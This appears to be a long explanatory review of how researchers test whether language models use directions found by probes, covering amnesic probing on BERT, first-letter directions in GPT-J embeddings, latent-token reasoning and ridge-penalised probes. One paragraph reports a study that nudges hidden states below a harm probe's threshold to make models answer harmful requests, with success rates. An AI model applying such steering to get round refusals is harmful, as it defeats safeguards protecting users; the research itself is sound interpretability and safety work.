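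Giulianelli and colleagues used probes to predict from the network's internal vectors whether the verb should be singular or plural. On sentences that the network later got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared. So the researchers stopped the network just after the subject and compared the probes' predictions with the correct label. They then moved the vectors slightly in the direction that reduced the probes' error and let the network process the rest of the sentence.

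Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. These are net gains of three and 18 correct answers, so the nonsense sentences provide most of the evidence. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the network scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests" before the change and clearly lower after it. Its scores for "issued in 2003" changed by less than 0.03 on a logarithmic scale. A comparison on a small set of other sentences also showed no strong disturbance.

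The gain shows that later processing responds to number in the direction that the probes found. It doesn't show that the network could have corrected itself, because the experimenters supplied the correct label. They did not compare this with random nudges, but there is no particular reason to expect random nudges to shift predictions towards the correct verb.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test which grammatical properties BERT relies on when it predicts words. Erasing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the same property along another. They therefore used iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear probe, erased its directions, and repeated this on what remained until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

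In the first experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to output, and its output was correct about 94% of the time. Elazar and colleagues then changed its final 768-dimensional vectors and measured its accuracy again.

| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
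| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Broad part of speech gives the clearest positive result. Erasing it lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 5. The start and end of phrases were also easy to decode, with probes about 25 points better than guessing the most common label, but erasing them did not reduce BERT's accuracy. The evidence is much weaker for Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that BERT also uses grammatical relations, because erasing them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing as many at random did nearly as much damage.

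Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure. Six cases are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general.

Elazar and colleagues tested whether erasure had removed more than the intended property by giving the correct labels back to the model as extra numbers and retraining the final step. Word accuracy recovered fully for broad part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other useful information. Recovery is not conclusive, because supplying the labels and retraining improved accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been erased.

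They then hid the target word, so that BERT had to predict it from context. Erasing broad part of speech lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while erasing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" and "a" fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", or "final" instead of "a". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after. These mistakes are better evidence that BERT uses part of speech than the drop in accuracy is, because losing that information should make it choose the wrong kind of word.

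The results also depended on the layer. With the target word hidden, erasing phrase boundaries had the most effect in the middle layers and little effect after the last layer. Later layers could also restore some of the erased information. With the word visible, erasing part of speech from one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of new probes on later layers by 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points when it was erased from a layer above the seventh.

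### Vectors that a model feeds back to itself

Some language models reason in vectors instead of words. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a method called Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), in which the model uses its final hidden state at one position as the input embedding at the next. These embeddings, called latent tokens, do not correspond to any word in the vocabulary. According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), researchers widely assume that the model reads them like a scratchpad.

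Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models to reason with five latent tokens and compared the results with those from reasoning written out in words. In one test, they trained a probe to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then made the smallest change to the hidden states that would lower the probe's estimate of harm below a threshold, to try to get the model to answer a harmful request.

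Changing the vectors for the written reasoning succeeded in 50.0% of cases for Llama 3 and 57.9% for Llama 2, compared with 5.0% and 0% for changing the latent tokens. The difference was small for Qwen 2.5, at 11.9% for written reasoning and 9.6% for latent tokens. A second test measured how often the same kinds of change made the models' answers sound happy. Between 47% and 100% of answers sounded happy after changes to the written reasoning, compared with 4% to 18% after changes to the latent tokens.

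An effect could be weak because the probe direction was wrong for latent tokens, rather than because the model ignores them. Zhang and colleagues' other test avoids this problem because it doesn't use a probe. They took 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and paired each question with the reasoning the model had produced for a different one.

| Model | Accuracy with written reasoning, before and after the swap | Accuracy with latent tokens, before and after the swap | Answers changed, written | Answers changed, latent |
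|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 52.8% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 73.1% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 62.3% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 74.9% | 23.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that latent tokens are placeholders that do not carry the reasoning. The accuracy figures support this for the exam questions, although swapping the latent tokens changed between 8% and 23% of answers, so they had some influence. But the models had learned to use latent tokens on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, and not on exam questions, so they may never have learned to store anything useful about the exam in the tokens.

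*The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) largely answers this objection by testing smaller models on the kind of puzzle they were trained on. Removing all the latent tokens from GPT-2 and three sizes of SmolLM2 changed the models' predictions by at most 1.0%. Such tests treat the latent tokens as a group. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) intervene on one step at a time, which can show whether an answer depends on some steps more than others.

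### Choosing the direction without a probe

A probe may draw its boundary between singular and plural in a different place from the model. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, avoid this risk by taking the direction from the model's own output. In "The key [blank] on the table", the model prefers "is". To make it prefer "are", they increase the gap between the two scores:

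margin = score of "are" − score of "is"

In the last layer, each score is the product of the hidden state h and the word's output vector, plus a constant. The margin therefore rises fastest when h moves in the direction u(are) − u(is). The method takes 30 small steps in this direction, changing only h. In earlier layers, it calculates the best direction by working backwards through the later layers.

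Raising only the score of "are" would be simpler but can fail. If the output vector for "is" were exactly twice the one for "are", any change that raised the score of "are" would raise the score of "is" by twice as much. In a test on Llama 3 8B, using only the target word lowered completeness from 0.94 to 0.74.

Khorasani and colleagues evaluated the new method with Canby and colleagues' scores. On subject–verb agreement in Wikipedia sentences, it had a reliability of 0.87 in Llama 3 8B and 0.89 in the much smaller Pythia-70M, compared with 0.77 and 0.49 for AlterRep. But on another grammatical task in Llama 3, it scored 0.63, while a method that follows a probe's gradient scored 0.96.

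These scores use probes to measure the effect of a direction taken from the model's output, whereas amnesic probing takes its directions from probes and measures the effect on the output, so the two methods do not test use in the same way. In the last layer, where Khorasani and colleagues ran their main experiments, the arithmetic guarantees that the margin between "are" and "is" grows, whether or not the model uses the subject's number. High completeness also means that a probe for subject number changes its reading along with the verb. But a probe at that layer might only be detecting which verb the model is about to produce, so this is weak evidence that the subject's number determined the verb.

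## Does GPT-J use the letter information in its token embeddings?

GPT-J is an open language model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. Like most language models, it receives tokens rather than the letters inside them, but it can still spell many of its tokens. MW and JB tested whether it spells them using letter information stored in the embeddings. Their study is a good test case because it applies both linear probes and perturbations to input embeddings, and because a spelling question has a clear right answer. GPT-J is several generations old, so the results don't show how well current models spell.

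### How letters get into the embeddings

In *What do tokens know about their characters*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) had already found that a token's letters can be decoded from its embedding. For each letter of the alphabet, they trained a non-linear probe to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contained that letter. Half the tokens did, so chance accuracy was 50%. They tested the probes on held-out tokens and kept forms of the same word, such as "walk" and "walked", on the same side of the split. Probes given random vectors instead of embeddings scored close to chance.

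For GPT-J, they reported an average F1 score of 93.70 out of 100. F1 combines the share of a probe's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The figure is probably too high because it seems to cover only the letter Z, as Sato and Sasano (2026) point out in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* The breakdown by letter supports this, since vowels scored between 83 and 86 and only rare letters such as Q and Z scored above 93. When Sato and Sasano repeated the test on all 26 letters, accuracy was 88.0%. Longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, and embeddings reflect length, so they also ran a version in which tokens with and without each letter were equally long. Accuracy was then 84.0%, still far above chance.

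Some of the letter information comes from grammar. About 12% of English words contain a Y, but 85% of adverbs do, so an embedding that marks a word as an adverb also provides evidence that it contains a Y. But when Kaushal and Mahowald gave probes only a token's likely part of speech and type of name, the best average score was 61.24, so grammar can't be the whole explanation.

The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, is another source of letter information. Sato and Sasano trained small models on text in which they had replaced every letter at random. Probes on these models scored 50.0%, as expected, when each whole word was a token, but 58.2% when a standard tokeniser had cut the words into pieces. A standard tokeniser joins some pairs of letters before others, so the letters at the start of one token affect where the previous token ends. A model that learns which tokens tend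 to follow each other therefore also learns a little about their letters.

Letters can thus enter the embeddings as a by-product of ordinary prediction, even if the model never uses them to spell.

### A probe direction for each first letter

MW and JB replaced the non-linear probes with linear ones and found that they did almost as well. They then needed a spelling question that GPT-J could answer with a single token, so that they could change an embedding and see whether the answer changed. Asking whether a token contained a certain letter didn't work, because GPT-J answered "yes" to almost everything, although it could often spell the same words correctly one letter at a time. It was much better at naming a token's first letter, and after two worked examples ("heaven" begins with H and "same" with S), it was right for about 96.7% of more than 20,000 tokens.

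They also trained 26 linear probes, one for each first letter. To get a single prediction from them, they calculated the cosine similarity between a token's embedding x and each probe's weight vector w:

similarity = (w·x) / (length of w × length of x)

The prediction is the letter with the highest similarity. It was correct for about 98.7% of the 46,893 GPT-J tokens made up only of letters, with or without a leading space.

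That figure includes the tokens on which MW and JB trained the probes, so it is not a held-out score. Each probe has 4,096 weights, enough to pick out a few hundred unrelated vectors by memorising them, and few tokens begin with letters such as X. MW and JB acknowledge that their probes may have overfitted. One sign is that their linear probes for whether a token contains a letter beat the earlier non-linear ones on J, Q, X and Z, although a non-linear probe can do everything a linear one can.

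MW and JB reply that they wanted to know whether GPT-J uses the directions, not whether the probes would work on other data. Perturbing the embeddings does address the first question. But if a probe has partly memorised its training tokens, its direction partly reflects those specific tokens, so pushing their embeddings along it may also disturb other information that identifies them. Testing on held-out tokens would also have made the perturbation results easier to interpret.

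MW and JB suspected that GPT-J compares embeddings with directions like these, because the two accuracies were so similar. However, the probe rule and GPT-J mostly failed on different tokens, and if GPT-J were following the same rule, it should fail on the same ones.

### Pushing a token away from its first letter

MW and JB then applied the pushing formula, x − k(x·u)u, with u as the direction for the token's own first letter, such as the P direction for "peace". They replaced the original embedding in the prompt with the changed one and asked for the first letter again.

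| Change to the embedding | GPT-J names the wrong letter | The probe rule names the wrong letter |
|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | about 3.3% | about 1.3% |
| Erasure (k = 1) | about 5.5% | 25.6% |
| Reflection (k = 2) | 25.2% | 97.5% |

After erasure, GPT-J still named the right letter for about 94.5% of more than 1,000 tokens, only about 2 points below its usual accuracy. One reason may be that zero is still a relatively high similarity. Most embeddings have a slightly positive similarity to the direction for their own first letter and a slightly negative one to the other 25. Suppose the token "Meg" has a similarity of 0.08 to the M direction, −0.01 to the E direction and −0.02 or less to the rest. Erasure reduces the 0.08 to zero, which is still the highest of the 26, but reflection turns it into −0.08, so E becomes the highest.

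After reflection, GPT-J named the wrong first letter for 265 of 1,052 tokens. In 91% of these cases it named another letter from the same token, most often the second. For a word with five other letters, a random guess would match one of them only a fifth of the time. This suggests that reflection weakened the information about the first letter and left information about the others in place.

MW and JB next increased k in steps up to 29. GPT-J's answer changed from H to A for "hatred" at k = 2, from N to E for "neg" at k = 5 and from C to R for "car" at k = 17. For "contact", the answer was still C at k = 29. The first new answer was the token's second letter in 41.7% of cases, its third in 24.3% and a letter not in the token in 13.7%.

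These errors are more informative than a fall in accuracy alone, but the study gives no first-letter results for pushes of the same size in random directions. GPT-J might answer with one of a token's other letters whenever the token's embedding is disturbed, in which case the errors would not be specific to the letter directions.

### Does the word keep its meaning?

A large push might also have made the whole token unrecognisable. To check, MW and JB asked GPT-J for a typical definition of the changed token, using 189 English words for which GPT-J's first wrong answer was the second letter. For "hatred", GPT-J stopped answering H at k = 2 but still gave the definition "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility" at k = 10. The definition was circular by k = 20, and by k = 40 it described a person who did not belong to a particular group. For "write", GPT-J stopped answering W at k = 14, and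 the definition was still intact at k = 20.

Almost all the words kept their meaning well past the point where GPT-J's first-letter answer changed. MW and JB judged this by reading the definitions and gave no overall score. They chose words for which the pushes had worked neatly, so other tokens might not keep their meaning as well.

Some geometry helps to explain the result. If an embedding has a cosine similarity of c to the probe direction, the push multiplies its length by

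√(1 − c² + (k − 1)²c²)

With c = 0.05, this comes to 1.02 at k = 5, 1.38 at k = 20 and 5.05 at k = 100. The part of the embedding that lies along the letter direction is so small that the push at k = 5 reverses it and makes it four times as large but hardly changes the vector's length. Only much larger pushes make that part larger than the rest of the vector.

### Adding a different first letter

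MW and JB next tested whether adding a letter's direction to a token's embedding is enough to make GPT-J name that letter as the token's first. They took 100 tokens and chose three random letters for each, excluding its real first letter. In each trial, they added 0.005 times the weight vector of the chosen letter's probe to the embedding. GPT-J named the new letter in 94% of the 300 trials and the original letter in the other 18. In 16 of those 18, the new letter was Q, X, Y or Z. The probes for these letters have the shortest weight vectors, so the same multiple changed the embedding less. When they scaled all the vectors to the same length, the success rate rose to 98%.

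This is the best evidence in the study that GPT-J responds to the directions. Random damage might stop it from naming the right letter, but would not make it name the other letter the experimenter had chosen.

However, the push also affected meaning, and the damage grew with its size.

| Length of the added vector | GPT-J names the new letter | GPT-J's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | almost never | mostly accurate |
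| 0.61 | 98% of the time | some become inaccurate |
| 1.21 | nearly always | many are unrelated to the word |

GPT-J's embeddings lie at an average distance of about 1.00 from their centre, and none is further than 1.31. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated vectors are usually almost at right angles. Adding a vector of length 0.61 should therefore move a typical embedding to a distance of about √(1² + 0.61²) = 1.17, near the edge of the normal range. Adding one of length 1.21 should move it to about 1.57, well outside that range. MW and JB measured distances of roughly 1.5 to 1.7 for the longer vector.

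Even the middle setting distorted GPT-J's definitions of some words. It still defined "bit" as a unit of information after D, W or L was added, but after V was added, it defined "artisan" as a person who lives in a rural area and works in the fields. A perturbation that reliably changes the letter can therefore change other things about the token, so it is hard to argue that the direction encodes only the first letter.

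### How much does GPT-J depend on these directions?

The directions influence GPT-J's answers, but MW and JB conclude that other mechanisms must also contribute. As k increased, the probe rule failed at an average k of 1.137, just past erasure, while GPT-J kept answering correctly under pushes about four times as large. At k = 5, the probe rule was right for 0.5% of tokens, below the roughly 4% expected from guessing, but GPT-J was still right about words such as "racial" and "write".

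The embedding may also hold the first letter along other directions. The amnesic probing experiments on BERT had to remove dozens or hundreds of directions before new probes failed, whereas MW and JB removed one. Alternatively, GPT-J's later layers may identify the token from the rest of its embedding and then retrieve its spelling. Applying amnesic probing to first letters in GPT-J's embeddings would help to distinguish these explanations. If GPT-J still named the right letter afterwards, the second would be more likely.

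### Where four later models keep their spelling

*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) found signs of such recall in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Amber 6.7B. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time when spelling out single tokens. Llama 3 spelled 94.41% of tokens without a mistake, and Amber 58.86%.

Linear probes could not extract the letters from these models' embeddings, so Hiraoka and Inui used non-linear ones and tested them on held-out tokens. The probes identified the first letter with over 80% accuracy in every model except Amber, where they did much worse. Their accuracy fell with each later letter, and the gap between it and the models' spelling accuracy widened.

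The researchers then probed the hidden states in each layer. Probe accuracy rose sharply partway through the network, a little before the middle in Llama 3, and by the last layer it matched the models' own spelling accuracy. In all the models except Amber, attention to the token being spelled peaked in the layer where probe accuracy jumped. In Llama 3, switching off the 100 neurons that most influenced a given letter position did little harm for the first two letters and more from the third onwards. This fits the idea that the model needs more processing in later layers to produce later letters.

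Hiraoka and Inui computed the layer scores from hidden states at the position just before the model writes a letter. In the last layers, that vector must indicate the next letter or the model could not write it. The text also already contains the earlier letters, which limit what the next one can be, as when a word starts with T and O. The rise in accuracy therefore shows where the model assembles its answer, not that the vector at the token's own position gains letters from layer to layer.

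The failure of linear probes on these embeddings seems to contradict the 98.7% for GPT-J. Hiraoka and Inui mention it only in a footnote, without figures, so it is unclear how badly the probes did. The models differ, but the GPT-J test was also easier in at least three ways. It included the tokens the probes were trained on. It also included variants of the same word, with and without a capital or a leading space, while the later study used only lower-case tokens that begin a word. Finally, it included tokens with fewer than five letters, which the later study left out, and letters are easier to read from short tokens. In one of Sato and Sasano's small models, probes for whether a token contained a given letter were right 80.4% of the time for tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% for those of seven or more.

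Testing a linear probe of GPT-J's embeddings on held-out words would show how much these differences matter. All variants of a word would need to be on the same side of the train-test split. Until someone runs that test, the 98.7% is weak evidence that GPT-J's embeddings encode first letters in a linear form that extends to other tokens.

### First-letter directions in hidden states

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that linear probes can find a token's first letter in the hidden states of a later model, Gemma 2 2B. They trained the probes on the hidden state at the token's position in a first-letter prompt and tested them on held-out tokens. They were mainly studying sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a hidden state by adding up a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction belongs to a unit called a latent, and researchers hope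 that each latent will correspond to one concept.

In layer 3, one latent was active on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short". A latent specific to the word "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to the S probe direction, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

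Removing the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's score for S relative to the other letters. Chanin and colleagues then removed only the part of the latent that did not lie along the probe direction. This had no significant effect, so the part along the probe direction accounted for the latent's effect on the answer. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same first-letter task to measure how often a new kind of autoencoder leaves gaps like the one at "short".

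The Gemma result looks clearer than the one for erasure in GPT-J, but the measurements differ. Chanin and colleagues measured a change in scores, which can be large even if the model's answer stays the same. MW and JB counted wrong answers, so they could have missed a similar effect. The detailed test in Gemma covers just one word, and it worked because it intervened early enough in the network. After layer 17, changes at the token's position had little effect, since attention had already moved information about the first letter to the end of the prompt.

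A model can encode letters and still answer a spelling question badly, as GPT-J did when asked whether a token contained a given letter. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models from 2024 how often a letter occurred in a word. The models did about as well as guessing, although linear probes could read the count from early and middle layers on words the probes had not been trained on. The study attributes the wrong answers mainly to feed-forward blocks in the last two layers, which lower the score of the correct count.

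### Building spelling into the embeddings

Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, supply the letters directly, so that the model doesn't have to infer them. Each token's embedding is the average of two vectors:

embedding = ½ (ordinary token vector + spelling vector)

The spelling vector is a scaled sum of learned vectors for the token's first 16 bytes, which in English are usually its first 16 characters. The method rotates each vector by an amount that depends on its byte's position, because otherwise "tap" and "pat" would have the same spelling vector.

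Rabe and colleagues trained models of up to about 800 million parameters with and without this change. They estimate that models with the new embeddings need about 8% less computation to predict equally well. The largest model also improved at counting letters, from 12.6% to 27.4%, and at naming the letter in a given position, from 10.3% to 16.2%.

Correct spelling explains only part of the improvement in prediction. As a control, the researchers gave each token the spelling of another token chosen at random. The prediction error was 2.912 with ordinary embeddings, 2.897 with the correct spellings and 2.901 with the wrong ones, so the wrong spellings reduced the error by nearly three quarters as much as the correct ones. The improvement on spelling questions is more direct evidence that the model uses the letters, but the study doesn't report how the model did on those questions with the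 wrong spellings.

Results from these small models are weak evidence about the best ones. In November 2025, according to Rabe and colleagues, the leading chatbots could count the Rs in "strawberry" but still made mistakes on variants, such as misspelled or invented words. The researchers had looked for questions that would cause mistakes, and newer models have since replaced those chatbots.

The change did not help with reversing a word. Both versions of the largest model scored 0% on 100 examples and consistently wrote the word forwards, even though every embedding in one version included the letters and their positions.

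## Why can a probe point in a direction the model does not use?

MW and JB could usually change GPT-J's answer by adding a letter's probe direction to a token's embedding. In other cases, a probe is accurate, but changing the vector along its direction has no effect on the model. One reason is that researchers fit a probe only to predict a label, so the most accurate probe may rely heavily on parts of the vector that the model ignores.

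### Weights that cancel noise

Brain researchers met this problem before it arose for language models. They train classifiers to predict from brain recordings what a person is doing or seeing, and they often took a large weight on a measurement channel as a sign that the channel picks up the relevant brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that this can be wrong. They imagine a recording with two channels:

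channel 1 = signal + heartbeat

channel 2 = heartbeat

Subtracting the second channel from the first gives the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). Channel 2 gets as much weight as channel 1 although it contains none of the signal. In another of their examples, channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and channel 2 alone has 0.04. The noise in the two channels is correlated, so the weights (1, 2) raise the correlation to 0.92, even though they give channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1.

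Haufe and colleagues recommend converting the weights into an activation pattern, which describes how each channel changes with the signal. The pattern is the covariance of each channel with the classifier's score. In the heartbeat example, only channel 1 varies with the signal, so the pattern is (1, 0).

The difference matters for perturbations. Suppose the two channels are two numbers in a hidden state, and an experimenter wants to raise the signal by 1. Adding (1, 0) does this. Adding (0.5, −0.5), a step along the probe direction, raises the probe's score by the same amount but also lowers the heartbeat by 0.5, which changes anything else the model computes from the heartbeat. If the model uses only the first number, the step has half the intended effect.

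Probes on language models show a similar gap. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared the weights and patterns of 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine similarity between them was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. The pattern was almost identical (cosine similarity 0.99) to the mean difference, the average vector for one label minus the average for the other. It also changed less than the weights when the probes were retrained on different questions.

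In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) added the concept to the images themselves, so they could compare the classifier weights and the patterns with the correct direction. For example, they put a timestamp on medical images and measured how it changed the vectors inside a vision network. The patterns were closer to the true change in every layer they tested, but the classifier weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

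### The weight on each direction

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) derive how much weight a probe gives each direction when it predicts a number, such as a year. They describe the vectors by their principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the vectors' coordinates are uncorrelated. This lets them calculate the best weight for each direction separately.

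For one such direction, let zⱼ be the coordinate of example j and fⱼ the number to predict, both shifted so that their averages are zero. The probe's weight w minimises

Σⱼ (w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is a penalty on large weights, whose strength is λ. Ordinary least squares has no penalty (λ = 0), while ridge regression has a positive one. At the minimum, the slope is zero:

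Σⱼ zⱼ(w zⱼ − fⱼ) + λw = 0

Solving for w and dividing top and bottom by the number of examples, n, gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

Here the covariance is between the coordinate and the target, and the variance is that of the coordinate. Without a penalty, a direction along which the vectors barely vary can get a very large weight, because the formula divides by a tiny number. The covariance is rarely exactly zero, even for a direction unrelated to the target. In a sample of n examples, chance alone typically produces a covariance of about

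(standard deviation along the direction × standard deviation of the target) / √n

The table compares a noise direction with a real one, assuming 8,000 examples and a target with a standard deviation of 1. The examples have a standard deviation of 0.01 along the noise direction and 2 along the real one, which has a correlation of 0.5 with the target.

| Direction | Covariance | Variance | Weight, no penalty | Weight, λ = 10,000 |
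|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | about 0.00011 | 0.0001 | about 1.1 | about 0.00009 |
| Real | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The penalty adds 10,000/8,000 = 1.25 to both variances. This is thousands of times the variance of the noise direction but less than a third of that of the real direction. If the vectors had only these two directions, the probe direction would be 77° from the real one without the penalty and almost identical to it with the penalty.

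The large weight on noise hardly affects the probe's predictions. It typically changes the score by 1.1 × 0.01 = 0.011, while the real direction changes it by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. But a hidden state can have thousands of noise directions, and with n examples, each fits about 1/n of the target's variance by chance. With 8,000 examples, 4,000 noise directions would together fit about half of that variance.

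The formula also explains the heartbeat example. The shared heartbeat makes the two channels rise and fall together, so their sum varies a lot and their difference varies little. The probe therefore puts most of its weight on the difference. The covariance is real here, and a modest penalty doesn't remove the weight on channel 2. If the signal has variance 1 and the heartbeat has variance 10, the weights are proportional to (10 + λ/n, −10). Setting λ/n to 1 gives (11, −10), and only a very large value such as 100 brings the direction close to (1, 0).

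Haufe and colleagues warn that a penalty does not make weights interpretable. In their simulations with 64 channels, the weights of an unpenalised classifier correlated at 0.44 with the true pattern. The better of two penalties raised this to 0.76, but patterns calculated from the same classifiers reached at least 0.96. As λ grows without limit, the weights become proportional to the covariances, which are the pattern itself when there is a single target.

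### Distributed alignment search

To test whether the model uses the probe directions, Emneby and colleagues needed a direction chosen for its effect on the output. They used distributed alignment search, a method that learns where to make an interchange. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023).

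Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for it with a tiny network that should answer "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. The network mixes the inputs into two hidden numbers:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. For the inputs (0, 1), the hidden numbers are (−0.34, 0.94) and the answer is "false". For (1, 1), they are (0.60, 1.28) and the answer is "true".

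The network stores the first input separately, along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which combines both hidden numbers. Replacing the first case's part along that direction with the second case's gives (0.60, 1.28) and the correct answer, "true", since both inputs now count as 1. An experimenter who thinks that h₁ stores the first input would instead copy only h₁ from the second case into the first. The hidden numbers would then be (0.60, 0.94), which add up to 1.54, and the answer would stay "false".

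Distributed alignment search finds such directions in four steps.

1. Run the model on two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Make an interchange along a candidate direction, from the source into the base.
3. Compare the output with what it should be if that direction carried the property.
4. Adjust the direction to reduce the error, and repeat with other pairs while the model stays frozen.

The method can use several directions at once. It needs no probe, but it does need to know the correct output after each interchange.

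A direction trained to change the output will tend to change it, so this alone is weak evidence that the model uses that direction. Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on networks with random weights. It gave them no control over the output of small networks, but some control when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. They also found that control over the output doesn't establish what the directions represent. In a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, they found directions that seemed to encode whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But these directions could be split almost perfectly into separate parts for the identity of each word, so BERT might not have stored the relation itself.

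### Birth years in Llama 2

Emneby and colleagues compared probes with and without a penalty in two models. The first was a four-layer transformer that predicts the next symbol generated by a random process with three hidden states. The best prediction depends on how likely each state is, so the researchers could calculate the correct output for any change to those probabilities.

The probe without a penalty recovered the probabilities with an error of about 0.0001, and the ridge probe did so with an error of 0.004. But changing the vectors according to the more accurate probe had almost no effect on the output. Its intervention loss, the average squared gap between the output after the change and the correct output, was 0.214, compared with 0.00195 for the ridge probe and 0.00188 for distributed alignment search.

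Testing on held-out data would not have revealed the problem, because the probe without a penalty was about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on held-out sequences and still had no effect. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of that probe's squared weight. Emneby and colleagues leave open why that direction covaries with the target. Variation this small could be rounding error in the computer's arithmetic, so the toy model may be an extreme case.

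The second model was Llama-2-7B. The researchers gave it 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and trained probes to predict the person's birth year from the layer 8 hidden state at the end of the name. They then took two people, for example one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and swapped the components of their hidden states along the probe direction. If Llama uses that direction, its prediction for the first person should move towards the 1980s. The intervention loss is the average squared distance, in decades, between the prediction and the second person's true decade.

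| Direction | Probe error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the direction from distributed alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The loss is also 13.7 when the model is left unchanged, so the interchange along the first direction did not reduce it. Using the ridge probe's direction roughly halved the loss, to 7.1. The square root of 7.1 is about 2.7, so the predictions were still typically 2.7 decades off, compared with 3.7 for the unchanged model. Some of the remaining error may come from birth years that Llama gets wrong, since the target was always the true decade.

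The first interchange was also a much smaller edit. The standard deviation along its direction is about 0.14, compared with 2.0 for the ridge probe, so swapping real values moves the vector about 13 times less. The result shows that normal variation along this direction doesn't affect the answer, but not what a large push would do. Emneby and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a useful direction among the 100 components with the most weight in this probe, and found none.

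A bias toward high-variance directions cannot explain the ridge probe's success either. The probe direction has little weight on the largest principal component, whose variance is about 6,700 times the variance along the probe direction.

The recommendation to use a penalty has limits:

- Emneby and colleagues chose λ by intervention. They fitted about a dozen ridge probes to predict birth years and picked the one with the lowest intervention loss. It is informative that a direction fitted only for prediction came so close to one trained on outcomes, but a researcher without intervention data would not know which λ to choose. Held-out error would have favoured the penalty in Llama (0.28 against 0.38) and rejected it in the toy model.
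- They tested only one large model, on one property.
- Their probes are regressions that predict numbers, while most probes are classifiers.
- The derivation explains why a probe without a penalty can go wrong. It doesn't guarantee that a ridge probe will find a direction the model uses.

### Classifiers and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested classifiers in three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They calculated a series of directions from the formula

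(C + λI)⁻¹ × mean difference

where C is the covariance of the vectors within each class and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that allows for correlated noise, as in the heartbeat example, and a very large λ gives the mean difference itself. For each direction, they measured how well it separated the two classes and how strongly adding it to the hidden states changed the model's behaviour. Some directions might do better merely by disturbing the model more, so the researchers set the size of each push to cause the same average change in predictions on unrelated sentences.

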